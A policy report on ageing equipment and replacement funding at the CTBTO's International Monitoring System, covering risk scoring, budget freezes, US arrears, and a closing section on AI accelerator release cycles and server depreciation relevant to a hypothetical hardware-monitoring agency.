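The CTBTO's staff first collected records, which Perez Campos and Grobbelaar list as the organization's equipment inventory, problem reports, failure analyses and spending history. Staff also consulted station operators, manufacturers and the managers of other seismic networks, such as France's Geoscope.

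They then divided each type of station into subsystems by function. An infrasound station, for example, has pressure sensors, digitizers, computers and a system, typically made of pipes, that reduces wind noise. To estimate lifespans, the staff used the evidence described in the first section and also considered whether technicians could repair a part and whether the CTBTO wanted to use the same model across the network. These two considerations can conflict. A repairable digitizer can stay in service longer, but if only a few stations use that model, retiring it early may save money on separate spares and training.

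Failure records alone can understate how long equipment lasts. Suppose a network bought ten digitizers at the same time. Four failed after an average of eight years, and six still work after 14. The average age at failure is eight years, but the average lifespan of all ten would be 11.6 years even if the remaining six failed today. Replacing parts before they fail also makes lifespans harder to estimate, because nobody learns how long those parts would have lasted.

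Engineers are also looking for signs of trouble in individual machines, so that they can rely less on average lifespans. In *Augmented State of Health Sensors for Predictive Failure analysis*, Woods (2025) presents extra sensors as a response to rising costs and limited budgets. In *Predictive Analytics for radionuclide systems of the International Monitoring System*, Suarez (2025) explains that operators of radionuclide stations usually watch for large departures from normal readings, and proposes analysing the data for subtler changes. This could give early warning of a worn pump, but not of a manufacturer ending support for a digitizer that still works.

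### Turning age into a risk score

Doury, Ketata and Kramer explain in *Modelling IMS seismic and infrasound networks sustainment needs* how CTBTO staff rank stations for replacement work. The staff score each subsystem on its probability of failure and on the impact of a failure. For an infrasound sensor, the probability score depends on its age as a percentage of its expected life. The impact score depends on whether anyone still makes or supports the sensor, and on how many sensor sites the station has, because a station with eight sites can tolerate the loss of one better than a station with four. The staff then weight and combine the scores for the whole station, and take its data availability into account.

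They have not given their thresholds or weights, so the following example uses invented ones. A subsystem's probability score is 1 if it has used less than half its expected life, 2 up to 75%, 3 up to 100%, 4 up to 125% and 5 beyond that. Its impact score is 1 if a manufacturer still makes it, 2 if the manufacturer only supports it and 3 if neither is true. A station with only four sites adds two points to each impact score. Risk is probability multiplied by impact, and the station's score is the average of its subsystems. Here is the result for an infrasound station with four sites in 2026:

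| Subsystem | Age / expected life | Share of life used | Probability | Availability | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 12 / 15 years | 80% | 3 | Still made | 3 | 9 |
| Digitizers | 14 / 10 years | 140% | 5 | No longer made or supported | 5 | 25 |
| Computers | 2 / 5 years | 40% | 1 | Still made | 3 | 3 |
| Wind-noise pipes | 16 / 20 years | 80% | 3 | Still made | 3 | 9 |
| **Whole station** | | | | | | **11.5** |

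An eight-site station with identical equipment would score 5.5. If planners put stations scoring 10 or more into the 2026–2027 budget and those scoring 5 to 10 into the next one, the four-site station would be upgraded two years before the eight-site one.

An average can hide one very weak part. Suppose another four-site station has equipment slightly past its expected life, all of it still in production. Each part would score 12, and so would the station. It would rank above the station in the table, even though replacements of the same model would still be available for it and not for the other station. The CTBTO's planning software reduces this problem by also assigning a time frame to each subsystem, as Ketata and Doury describe in *Advancing Decision-Making and Sustainment of Seismic and Infrasound IMS Network*. Planners could therefore replace the digitizers first.

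A bigger weakness is that the software covers only sensors, digitizers, computers and wind-noise systems, at primary seismic, T-phase and infrasound stations. It leaves out power supplies and buildings, the main things operators say need work. It also ignores how hard a station is to reach. A station on an island with one ship a year will lose far more data from a failed sensor than a station near a city, but the two failures could receive the same score. Doury and colleagues want to add the missing subsystems, as well as remoteness, environmental conditions and supply problems. For now, they describe the results as recommendations, which experts and managers consider at planning meetings every six months.

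Scoring stations one by one also tends to miss failures that coincide. Suppose each of the 45 certified primary seismic stations is out of service 10% of the time. If the outages are unrelated, ten or more stations will be out at once only about 1% of the time. If ten stations use the same digitizer model and a software fault stops it, all ten go out at once, however low their individual scores. Planners would need a list of shared components to see this risk.

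### From scores to a 20-year bill

*The International Monitoring System Sustainment* (Pérez-Campos, Sid Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an assessment of the risk of downtime over the next two years, the next six years and beyond. Staff reassess the stations every six months and review their action plans every year. The CTBTO expects to update the whole strategy every six years.

Planners assign each upgrade to one of the CTBTO's two-year budget periods, starting with 2026–2027. They also have to allow for parts that need replacing more than once. In the example above, the computers are due in 2029, 2034, 2039 and 2044; the sensors in 2029 and 2044; the pipes in 2030; and the digitizers immediately and again ten years later. That makes nine replacements at one station in 20 years, although a crew could replace the computers and sensors on the same visit in 2029.

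The CTBTO prices this work using an average cost for each subsystem. Averages are suitable for estimating the cost of the whole network over 20 years, but they can be badly wrong for a single budget period. For example, replacing the same subsystem at ten stations might cost $200,000 at each of nine stations and $1.2 million at the tenth, which needs a chartered ship. The average of $300,000 gives the correct total of $3 million. But if the first budget period includes the remote station and one of the others, the plan allows $600,000 for work that costs $1.4 million. The CTBTO therefore needs either the ability to move money between periods or separate estimates for its most remote stations.

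Xyoli Pérez Campos, who directs the CTBTO's IMS division, described the result as a rolling 20-year strategy that spreads the work and smooths the cost, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025). Spreading out work that is already overdue means delaying some of it further, so part of the technical debt (the backlog of postponed replacements) remains for years.

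In November 2024 the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told member states that staying at the current level of funding "won't work" because it would put the network at high risk. In *Opening Statement of the Executive Secretary*, Floyd (2024) named two alternatives, an optimal scenario and a sensitivity analysis derived from it, which changes the assumptions to see how much the result moves. Lifespan is an obvious assumption to test, because a part's average yearly cost is its price divided by its lifespan. The yearly cost would fall by 17% if every part lasted 20% longer than expected, and rise by 25% if every part lasted 20% less.

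Perez Campos and Grobbelaar conclude that the cost estimates suggest a "critical funding gap", but give no total. Past spending gives a rough idea of the scale. Between 1997 and 2025 the CTBTO put $557.6 million into its fund for installing and upgrading IMS stations. If everything that money paid for lasted 25 years on average, replacing it would cost about $22 million a year at the original prices, or 16% of the organization's 2025 budget. The true figure could be lower, because some of the money went on upgrades and on site work that won't need repeating, or higher, because prices have risen since most of the stations were built.

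### How old the network is

Perez Campos and Grobbelaar also sort the stations by stage of life:

| Stage | Share of stations |
|---|---|
| Installation and certification | 4% |
| Operation and maintenance | 51% |
| Major improvement | 9% |
| Recapitalization | 36% |

The first figure roughly matches the CTBTO's own station count. At the end of 2025, 15 of the 321 planned stations (nearly 5%) were at the contract stage, under construction or awaiting certification.

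The last figure matters most for the budget. If it refers to the 301 installed stations, about 108 have reached the point of replacement or large-scale renovation. If every station needs one large project every 20 years, about 15 stations would fall due each year. Clearing a backlog of 108 over ten years would add 11 a year, for a total of 26. The CTBTO completed 13 such projects in 2025. Some of the 108 already had projects under way, so the real backlog is smaller, but the CTBTO would still have to work considerably faster to catch up.

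The CTBTO uses revalidations as a stand-in for replacements because it records their dates and because changing a subsystem normally triggers one. In *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*, Pérez Campos (2025) counts 273 certified stations, 60 of which have been revalidated at least once. By this measure, 78% of the stations have never had a major replacement.

The CTBTO's lists for 2025 provide a check on the measure. They include 13 completed projects and 11 revalidations, and ten facilities appear on both. Three completed projects on radionuclide equipment at Macquarie Island and Wake Island had no revalidation listed that year, while a station in Norway had a revalidation but no completed project listed. The measure therefore works reasonably well for counting major projects, apart from some differences in timing. It is less useful for judging a station's condition, because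 a revalidation may follow the replacement of one subsystem or of almost everything, and planners can learn little about the equipment in 2026 from a revalidation in 2008. Work that doesn't affect the data, such as a new roof, may not require revalidation.

Planners therefore also need the ages of individual parts. Pérez Campos uses the age distribution of digitizers as an example, and the software that Ketata and Doury describe groups digitizers by how much of their expected life they have used. A part's age is more informative than its station's age, because a 20-year-old station may have digitizers that are two years old or 20. In the invented example, which assumes a ten-year life, the two-year-old digitizers would score 1 for probability and the 20-year-old ones would score 5.

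### What station operators reported

Station operators know about problems that an equipment inventory misses, such as a leaking roof. *Station Operators Perspective as Input on the Development* (Pérez-Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco, 2025) describes a questionnaire of 40 questions on subjects including infrastructure, climate change and vandalism. The CTBTO received answers for 197 of the 301 installed stations, 91 of them seismic.

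About 60% of stations might need some work on their infrastructure, mainly the power system or housing. If that is a share of the stations that replied, it amounts to about 118 stations. The share for the whole network would then be between 39%, if none of the 104 stations that did not reply needed work, and 74%, if all of them did. Even the lower figure is substantial, but "some work" could mean anything from repairing a door to rebuilding a power supply, so the number of stations is a poor guide to the cost.

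Operators regarded the environment as the main risk, and some had already seen more frequent extreme weather. They expected environmental problems within one to six years, according to *Collaborating with Station Operators for Developing the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*. Changing conditions make past failure records a less reliable guide to future failures. A power supply that survived 20 years of mild summers may not last as long in hotter ones, and a shelter rebuilt to its original specification may be too weak for future storms.

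The questionnaire also asked about staff. Most stations have about five people helping to run them, and turnover is high enough that the CTBTO sees a need for regular training. Sergio Barrientos, who directs Chile's National Seismological Center, told the CTBTO's 2025 science conference that he worries about keeping key people because of what they know. A cost estimate based only on equipment lifespans would leave out the cost of replacing that knowledge.

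### The 62 projects of 2025

The CTBTO starts a replacement project either when a major failure has reduced the flow of data or when the equipment has reached the final phase of its life. Staff and station operators consider the station's failure history as well as the age of its parts. Robust parts can stay in service past their planned dates, so an air sampler that keeps breaking down at 70% of its expected life may be replaced before a digitizer at 140%.

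That is a sensible correction to a score based on age, but it can be taken too far. Parts that wear out often work well until shortly before they fail, so a clean record is less reassuring at 15 years than at five. A clean record also does not help a station find a spare part that the manufacturer no longer makes. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar list runaway costs from delayed maintenance or replacement among the risks to the network.

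The CTBTO named every project it worked on or finished in 2025. The table sorts them by type of facility.

| Type | Certified at end of 2025 | Projects in progress | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 11 | 1 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 1 | 3 |
| Infrasound | 54 | 12 | 2 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Radionuclide particles | 73 | 13 | 5 |
| Radionuclide noble gas | 26 | 12 | 2 |
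| **Total** | **319** | **49** | **13** |

At this rate, completing one project at every certified facility would take about 25 years. That is too slow for computers and digitizers, although technicians can replace many computers without a project of this kind. The rate could rise, as 49 projects are in progress. If the CTBTO finished them all within two years, it would be completing almost twice as many a year as in 2025.

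The CTBTO had projects at about a quarter of the primary seismic, infrasound and particle stations, but at fewer than 4% of the auxiliary seismic stations. This is probably because its regular budget does not pay to replace auxiliary equipment, which is unlikely to be new enough to explain the difference. Some host countries may also have done work that is not on the list.

The CTBTO is introducing a new generation of noble gas systems that are more sensitive and more reliable, and it installed five in 2025. These projects also improve the network, and not all of them are a response to ageing, so the total of 62 somewhat overstates how much worn-out equipment the CTBTO is replacing.

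### What ageing does to detection

The data centre in Vienna locates an underground explosion mainly by comparing the times at which its seismic waves reach different stations. It draws an ellipse around the calculated location to show the area in which the explosion probably happened. The ellipse usually grows when fewer stations contribute, and if there are too few, the centre may not recognize the signals as one event.

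The size of the ellipse matters because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar say the main risks of delaying replacement include a fall in the share of events that the centre can locate within that area, and failure to detect important events.

Pérez Campos illustrates the value of the network with North Korea's six nuclear tests:

| Date | Magnitude | IMS facilities installed | Stations used for the location | Area of the ellipse (km²) |
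|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.08 | 180 | 22 | 880 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.51 | 252 | 59 | 265 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.92 | 286 | 88 | 181 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.82 | 301 | 83 | 193 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.10 | 302 | 97 | 153 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.07 | 304 | 125 | 109 |

Between the first test and the last, the number of installed facilities rose from 180 to 304 and the area fell from 880 to 109 square kilometres. But the explosions also became much larger. The 2017 test shook the ground almost 100 times as strongly as the 2006 test (each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold increase in ground motion), so more stations could detect it and they could time the arrival of its waves more precisely. The facility count is also a loose measure because it includes infrasound and radionuclide facilities, which do not record seismic waves.

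Comparing some pairs of tests makes it easier to separate the two effects. Between September 2016 and September 2017, the CTBTO installed only two more facilities, but the area fell by 29% because the explosion was so much larger. Between February 2013 and January 2016, it installed 15 more, but the explosion was slightly smaller and the area grew by 7%. The network's growth probably helped between 2006 and 2009, when the CTBTO installed 72 facilities, but magnitude also rose by 0.43, so the new facilities were not responsible for all of the improvement.

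The number of stations used to locate a test is a much better guide to the area than the number installed. In theory, the area should be inversely proportional to the number used if the stations are well spread out and their timing errors are similar and independent. The table fits this pattern fairly closely, since the area multiplied by the number of stations used is between 13,600 and 19,400 for every test, even though the number used rose almost sixfold.

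This rule gives a rough idea of how ageing could affect the area. If three of the 22 stations used in 2006 had been out of service, the area would have grown to about 1,020 square kilometres, just over the limit for an inspection. For the 2017 test, the area would have stayed below the limit until only 14 of the 125 stations were left. The real effect depends on which stations fail, because losing the only station on one side of an explosion does more harm than losing one of several close together.

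Ageing therefore matters most for small explosions, which few stations can detect. According to Rudaw, Floyd told journalists in New York that the network would detect any nuclear explosion equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT, but he was much less confident about smaller ones. A government that wanted to hide a test would have good reason to keep it small. The CTBTO could have lost many stations and still located North Korea's later tests well, so those tests would be poor evidence of the network's condition.

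Perez Campos and Grobbelaar expect that the CTBTO would rely more on voluntary help and on governments' own monitoring if stations failed. Some governments have excellent seismic networks, so this might keep the chance of missing an explosion low. It would be less useful in a dispute, because a government accused of testing can more easily dismiss data from a rival than data from a shared network that its own experts can check.

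### A cost estimate by the organization that needs the money

The CTBTO wrote the study and would receive the money. In the 2024 statement, Floyd asked governments to "rebase the budget", or raise the starting point for future budgets, and made this a priority for a second term. Some of the CTBTO's sources also have an interest in replacement, since manufacturers sell the new equipment and station operators would generally prefer it to old. Most of these interests favour shorter lifespan estimates, though that doesn't mean the study's estimates are too short.

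The CTBTO sought outside advice from a guidance committee of international experts and consulted informally with member states, according to Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco. The committee was a "sounding board" for the choice of methods, a less demanding role than auditing the costs. The CTBTO has also kept major equipment running past its planned life for years, which is somewhat reassuring because an organization looking for excuses to buy new equipment would be unlikely to do that.

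Performance since the study does not yet show whether the warnings were exaggerated. The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026) acknowledges that data availability remained high in the first half of 2026, despite a frozen budget. But six months is short compared with equipment lives of ten or 20 years, and a network can use up its spare parts for some time before its data deteriorate. High overall availability could also hide problems in one technology, such as the decline at the primary seismic stations between 2014 and 2024.

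A better test would be to compare the risk scores with later failures. Staff reassess the stations every six months, so they should have about a dozen sets of scores by the first six-year update. If high-scoring stations lose much more data than low-scoring ones, governments will have good reason to trust the method; otherwise, the CTBTO may be planning to replace the wrong equipment. The comparison would have to allow for stations that received new equipment because of their high scores, since a successful replacement would otherwise look like a false alarm.

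## The budget freeze and the unpaid replacement bill, 2024 to 2026

The CTBTO's 20-year replacement plan began with the 2026–2027 budget, so member states had to decide in 2025 how much to pay for it. They had to decide before they could see whether the stations with high risk scores failed more often than the others, and they chose to freeze the budget.

### The request and the answer

When Floyd appealed in November 2024 to "rebase the budget", a small increase was already planned. The 2025 budget of $139.3 million was about $5.5 million, or 4%, higher than 2024's. Floyd expected $4.5 million of miscellaneous income to offset most of the rise, so member states' bills would go up by about $1 million in total. He warned that budgets could not keep growing more slowly than the organization's costs.

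In 2025 the CTBTO's staff gave governments detailed options and costings for the next stage of the plan. But Working Group A, the committee of member states that handles budgets and administration, recommended zero nominal growth, and the staff revised their proposal to match. The Commission adopted the revised proposal in November, which held the 2026 budget at $139.3 million. The European Union agreed with Floyd, in its *EU Statement on the occasion of the Sixty-Fifth Session* (2025), that the freeze would have consequences for sustaining the network.

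The decision came two weeks after President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. The day after the announcement, the United States cast the only vote against a United Nations resolution supporting the test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025). Working Group A had already held its last meeting of the year in mid-October, so the announcement did not prompt the committee's recommendation.

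Governments can still adjust the second year of a two-year budget. In its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session*, delivered in May 2026, the European Union supported the staff's proposed update for 2027. Working Group A nevertheless asked for a new version, and there was still no agreement in mid-June, according to the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (2026). The staff presented another version in July, which the EU also supported. The CTBTO's *Schedule of Sessions* lists meetings of Working Group A on 19–21 October and the full Commission on 25–27 November. No public report of the outcome seems to have appeared by early December.

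### What the accounts show about replacement

The CTBTO spent $158.0 million in 2025 against a budget of $139.3 million, partly because the total includes spending from an earlier surplus. The exchange rate probably also contributed to the gap. Member states pay in both dollars and euros, and the budget counts a euro as one dollar. At $1.10 to the euro, the same budget would be worth about $145 million.

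Of the $158.0 million, $23.5 million (15%) came from the Capital Investment Fund, which pays for installing and upgrading IMS stations. This is the closest figure in the accounts to replacement spending, but it also includes improvements and new stations, and other budgets may pay for some small replacements. A single year's figure can also mislead, because the CTBTO may pay for much of a project in the year before it is finished.

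The fund has received about 18% of the organization's resources since 1997, according to the CTBTO (2025). Much of the earlier money built stations where none had existed, so the drop to 15% doesn't show that the CTBTO is neglecting replacement. The 2025 spending would just cover the previous section's rough estimate that replacing everything the fund has bought would cost about $22 million a year at the original prices. But if prices have risen by half since the average purchase, replacement would cost about $33 million a year, and the fund would be about $10 million short before it began to clear any backlog.

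Alongside the freeze, member states gave up their claim to $12.4 million of the CTBTO's $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022–2023. Of the $12.4 million, $9.9 million went to sustaining the IMS and $2.3 million to training and other capacity building. The $9.9 million equals 42% of what the Capital Investment Fund spent in 2025, but it is a one-time sum that covers maintenance as well as replacement. Spread over 2026 and 2027, it provides about $5 million a year.

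Another surplus of that size looks unlikely soon, because member states are paying late. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected 84.3% of that year's dollar dues, compared with 95.4% a year earlier. For euro dues, the rate fell from 93.4% to 83.5%. Applied to the whole budget, the 2025 rates imply a shortfall of about $22 million, almost as much as the Capital Investment Fund spent all year. The actual shortfall was slightly smaller because miscellaneous income covered part of the budget. The CTBTO also left $5.3 million of its General Fund budget unspent, but, as at the IAEA, that money is available only if member states pay the dues that fund it.

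The collection rate doesn't show how many replacements the CTBTO postponed, how much each state owes, or whether the CTBTO will eventually get the money. The EU noted a slight improvement by May 2026 and asked for contingency plans in case dues remained unpaid. By the end of 2025, 104 of the 187 member states had paid in full, but a few large contributors account for much of the money. The United States has historically owed about 22% of the total. If that is still its share, the CTBTO could have collected at most 78% without a US payment, so the United States probably paid at least part of its 2025 dues.

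American arrears are a more obvious problem at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the ban on those weapons. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid US dues. It was considering pausing its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

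### What a frozen budget loses

The shortfall from a budget freeze grows each year because price increases compound. The table shows how much more the CTBTO would need each year to buy what $139.3 million bought in 2025.

| Yearly inflation | Shortfall in 2026 | Shortfall in 2027 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.8 million | $5.6 million | $8.4 million |
| 3% | $4.2 million | $8.5 million | $12.7 million |
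| 3.8% | $5.3 million | $10.8 million | $16.1 million |

Final inflation figures for these years do not exist yet. The highest rate in the table is the one the IAEA, also in Vienna, used for its own costs in both years. The CTBTO's costs may rise at a different rate because it ships more heavy equipment to remote places and pays many station operators outside Austria.

The $9.9 million from the surplus would offset the freeze if inflation averaged about 2.3%. At 3.8%, the CTBTO would still be $6.2 million short. However, the surplus money is only for the network, while inflation raises the cost of everything the organization does.

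The effect on equipment depends on what the CTBTO cuts. Like the IAEA, it can postpone spending on equipment more easily than salaries. It had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025, 13 more than a year earlier. At 3.8% inflation, taking the whole 2027 shortfall from the Capital Investment Fund would reduce the fund's spending to 46% below its 2025 level. Sharing the shortfall evenly would reduce the purchasing power of every activity by about 7%.

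Outsiders cannot calculate how these losses compare with the projected need, because the CTBTO has not published the total from its sustainment study. The sums in the table add to a gap that existed before the freeze, since a budget that kept up with inflation would only have preserved the level of funding that Floyd had already said "won't work".

In 2025 the CTBTO placed $96.0 million of orders and contracts, more than in 2024, when orders were already high. Some of the equipment ordered would arrive after the freeze began, which is another reason not to conclude much from the network's good performance in early 2026. In May the EU was already expressing concern about growing technical debt.

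### The case for restraint

The CTBTO has not publicly said which governments pressed for the freeze, but it has cited member states' financial constraints. Because member states seek consensus on the budget, a few determined governments could have been enough to secure the freeze.

Those governments have a reasonable case. The 2022–2023 surplus was roughly a tenth of two years' budget, and a finance ministry might well ask why an organization with that much left over needs more. Staff numbers were growing, and many stations had kept working beyond the planned life of their equipment. The treaty is also still not in force, more than 30 years after it opened for signature.

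The surplus is the strongest of these points, but it supports a one-off payment better than a permanent freeze, because digitizers and computers will need replacing whether or not there is a surplus that year. Giving up the whole surplus would have been a sensible compromise for governments that objected to higher dues, but they gave up only 47% of it.

The EU has taken a middle position. It wants adequate funding for the network and supported both versions of the 2027 update that it commented on, but is also willing to discuss savings. In particular, it wants the CTBTO's preparations for on-site inspections to suit a period that may require them. The organization planned a large inspection exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014. A smaller exercise might free money for some new station equipment, but only once, and inspectors also need the practice.

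Donations at their present level can't fill the gap. The EU has given more than €36 million in voluntary contributions since 2006, or about €1.8 million a year. Even at 2% inflation, the freeze would cost the CTBTO more than that yearly amount in its first year. EU donations also pay for training and other work that has little to do with replacing equipment.

### How the American arrears of 2002 to 2007 ended

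The CTBTO has had a worse shortfall in dues before. According to The Washington Times (2007), the United States had run up $38 million of debt since 2002, when its dues were about $23 million a year. The George W. Bush administration opposed the treaty and had decided to withhold about $800,000 a year intended for on-site inspections.

That decision accounts for only about $5 million of the debt. Much of the rest came from ordinary budgeting. The State Department asked Congress for only $14 million in 2006, citing general cuts, and then missed a deadline for requesting more the following year. Money that Congress had approved also did not reach Vienna in time.

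Under the Commission's rules, a state that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving its bill loses its vote, as the Arms Control Association's *Congress Must Remedy Past U.S. Funding Shortfalls* explains. The United States lost its vote in 2007 and regained it only after a larger payment in 2008:

| Date | US payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | $10.0 million | Too little to restore the vote |
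| February 2008 | $23.8 million | Vote restored |
| February 2009 | $20.5 million | Earlier arrears cleared, but $24 million still due for 2009 |

The first result comes from the Congressional Research Service (2007) and the second from a later report by the same agency. By January 2009 the United States had fallen behind and lost its vote again, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). A payment cleared the arrears a month later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Obama Shifts U.S. Stance on CTBTO Funding*. President Obama's administration then asked Congress for $26 million, the first request since the Clinton years large enough to cover a full year's dues.

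The late payments left the CTBTO with a projected shortfall of $29.1 million in 2007, more than a quarter of its $110 million budget. It assigned $4.6 million of the shortfall to the Capital Investment Fund. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Iran were also behind on their payments, so American money alone would not have solved the problem. The CTBTO still had about 80 stations to build, and warned that it could not complete the network unless the United States paid.

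The United States eventually paid its old debts, which is somewhat encouraging for the dues missing in 2025. But it took a change of administration to clear them, and losing the vote was a weak penalty. Some American officials were untroubled by it because the United States would still receive the data. A long delay could also do more damage now than in 2007, because it would hold up replacements at stations that governments already rely on, rather than mainly stations that had never sent any data.

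### Whether the United States pays twice

In *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, DiNanno complains of "double billing". The United States gives the CTBTO about $29 million a year, and its Defense Department spends millions more on the IMS stations on American territory. DiNanno says it may be the only country that pays for its own stations while subsidizing everyone else's. He proposes that the United States cover about 22% of the upkeep of its stations, in line with its share of the UN budget, and that the CTBTO pay the rest.

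DiNanno wrote this article for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He later became the US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, and he testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 2026 (DiNanno 2026). The article does not establish what the government's policy is, but he now has far more influence over that policy.

The complaint about paying twice is partly justified, because most host governments do not pay for their primary stations. It is less convincing as a claim that only the United States pays twice, because every host is supposed to maintain its own auxiliary seismic stations, and the CTBTO receives national contributions towards running some certified stations. The United States also gets data from countries where it could not install its own instruments, as intelligence officials noted during the earlier dispute over arrears,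 naming Iran and China.

The proposal would also move costs without reducing them. If the United States spent $10 million a year on its stations (an invented figure), the CTBTO would have to take over $7.8 million of that. Under a frozen budget, it would have to cut other work by that amount, which is a third of what the Capital Investment Fund spent in 2025. If members raised their dues instead, the United States would pay about $1.7 million of the increase and still save about $6.1 million. The change might be fair, but it would make the replacement problem worse unless other governments agreed to pay more.

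DiNanno also supports Congress's practice of paying for the monitoring system but not for the CTBTO's overheads in Vienna. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that separating the system from the organization would severely hamper it. That seems right for the analysts who interpret the data and the staff who order spare parts, but a donor can more reasonably ask for limits on other administrative costs. According to Floyd, verification accounted for 80% of the 2025 budget, which leaves at most a fifth for everything else.

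DiNanno's second demand is that host countries be held accountable for keeping their stations running full time. He cites a Russian station that shut down in 2019 after a failed test of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and a State Department report that China often blocks data from its stations. If these accounts are correct, a bigger replacement budget would not have prevented these gaps in the data, because faulty equipment did not cause them.

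Applying the same rule to every outage would be unfair, however, because a host waiting for a replacement part delayed by a supplier or customs may have done nothing wrong, unlike one that switches off a working station. The CTBTO would have to establish the cause of each outage before holding anyone responsible, and it has few good penalties. Withholding money from an operator whose power supply had failed would delay the repair further. Publishing each station's data availability, with the reason for every long gap, would be cheaper and would at least expose repeated deliberate shutdowns.

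Host countries also have some leverage because the network depends on their cooperation. In the ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016), Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, argued for continued American funding partly because of how other host countries might react if it stopped.

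## How quickly AI chips and data centres are replaced, 2020 to 2026

Unlike the CTBTO, an agency that monitored AI hardware would have to cope with owners constantly installing new kinds of equipment, and far more of it each year.

To plan for this, the agency would need to know how often designers release new AI accelerators (chips built for training or running AI models), how many years owners take to write off their cost, and how long they stay in use. People often confuse these three figures. Nvidia, the largest seller, now releases a new or improved accelerator about once a year. The big technology companies write off most of their servers over five or six years, and some accelerators have been running for seven or eight years.

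### About one new model a year

Most of the dates below come from *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025), produced for the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's dates mark first shipments, and Google's mark public previews of its TPUs, the accelerators it designs for itself. Those previews usually come at about the time production starts.

| Year | Nvidia | Google | Huawei |
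|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A100 (June) | TPU v4i (early in the year) | Ascend 910 (announced 2019) |
| 2022 | H100 (by October) | TPU v4 (May) | – |
| 2023 | – | TPU v5e (August), v5p (December) | Ascend 910B |
| 2024 | H200, B200 (late in the year) | TPU v6e (October) | Ascend 910C (limited production) |
| 2025 | B300 (middle of the year) | TPU v7 (November) | Ascend 910C (volume production) |

In 2026 Nvidia followed these with Rubin. It expected $20 billion of Rubin sales in the quarter ending in October, about a fifth of its data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Huawei said in September 2025 that it would release a new generation of Ascend chips in each of the next three years.

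Nvidia's main generations have come slightly closer together. The H100 followed the A100 after 28 months, the B200 came about two years later, and Rubin followed slightly less than two years after that. The H200 and B300 were improved versions released within a generation, but a monitoring agency might have to test those too.

An old chip model usually stays on sale for a while after its successor ships. Nvidia was still selling the H100 and H200, from its Hopper generation, in late 2025, about a year after it began shipping the B200, the first of the Blackwell generation. Hopper sales rose in the quarter after Nvidia called the changeover nearly complete. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Google changes over faster because it tends to switch a production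 line straight from one TPU to the next. At Huawei, the 910C rose from about 11% of the accelerators shipped in 2024 to 75% in 2025, according to estimates by You and colleagues.

A monitoring agency would therefore have to support each model for much longer than the gap between releases. If a company bought an H200 in late 2025 and used it for five years, the agency would still need spares and software for the Hopper generation in late 2030, eight years after Nvidia first shipped it.

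### Changes to racks, cooling and power

New generations also change the equipment around the chip. Companies typically installed the H100 in servers of eight, but they install most Blackwell chips in the NVL72, a rack of 72 that work closely together. The Rubin version also has 72 accelerators, with 36 ordinary processors, and ASUS was showing a fully liquid-cooled model in November, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026). Each rack holds 18 trays of four accelerators, and the manufacturer Supermicro offers a 1.8-megawatt cooling unit for these racks (ServerNews, *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт*, 2026).

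Power and networking are changing as well. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) describes a demonstration of 800-volt direct-current power. *英伟达Vera Rubin 2026量产 AI全产业链业绩集中兑现* (中财网, 2026) summarizes a broker's note that mentions cooling water at 45°C and network switches with built-in optical parts, though a note written for investors is weak evidence of what data centres have installed.

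A monitor designed for one generation of hardware may not fit the next. A sensor clipped to a cable in an eight-chip server might have no cable to clip to in an NVL72, and a power meter made for alternating current may not work on an 800-volt direct-current supply. The agency would also have trouble timing its orders. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reports rumours that Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber NVL144, had been delayed from 2027 to 2028, though the company insisted its plans were intact. If the rumours were right, an agency that had bought monitors for Kyber in advance would have them before the racks arrived, just as the IAEA had detectors ready at J-MOX years before the plant was.

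The number of chips depends on how a chip is defined. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. You et al. count three million, because each package contains two pieces of silicon and Huang counted both.

### How long companies expect servers to last

Four of the largest owners depreciate their servers over the following periods:

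| Company | Accounting life | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Cut from 6 to 5 for some equipment in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2022 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 5 in January 2025 |

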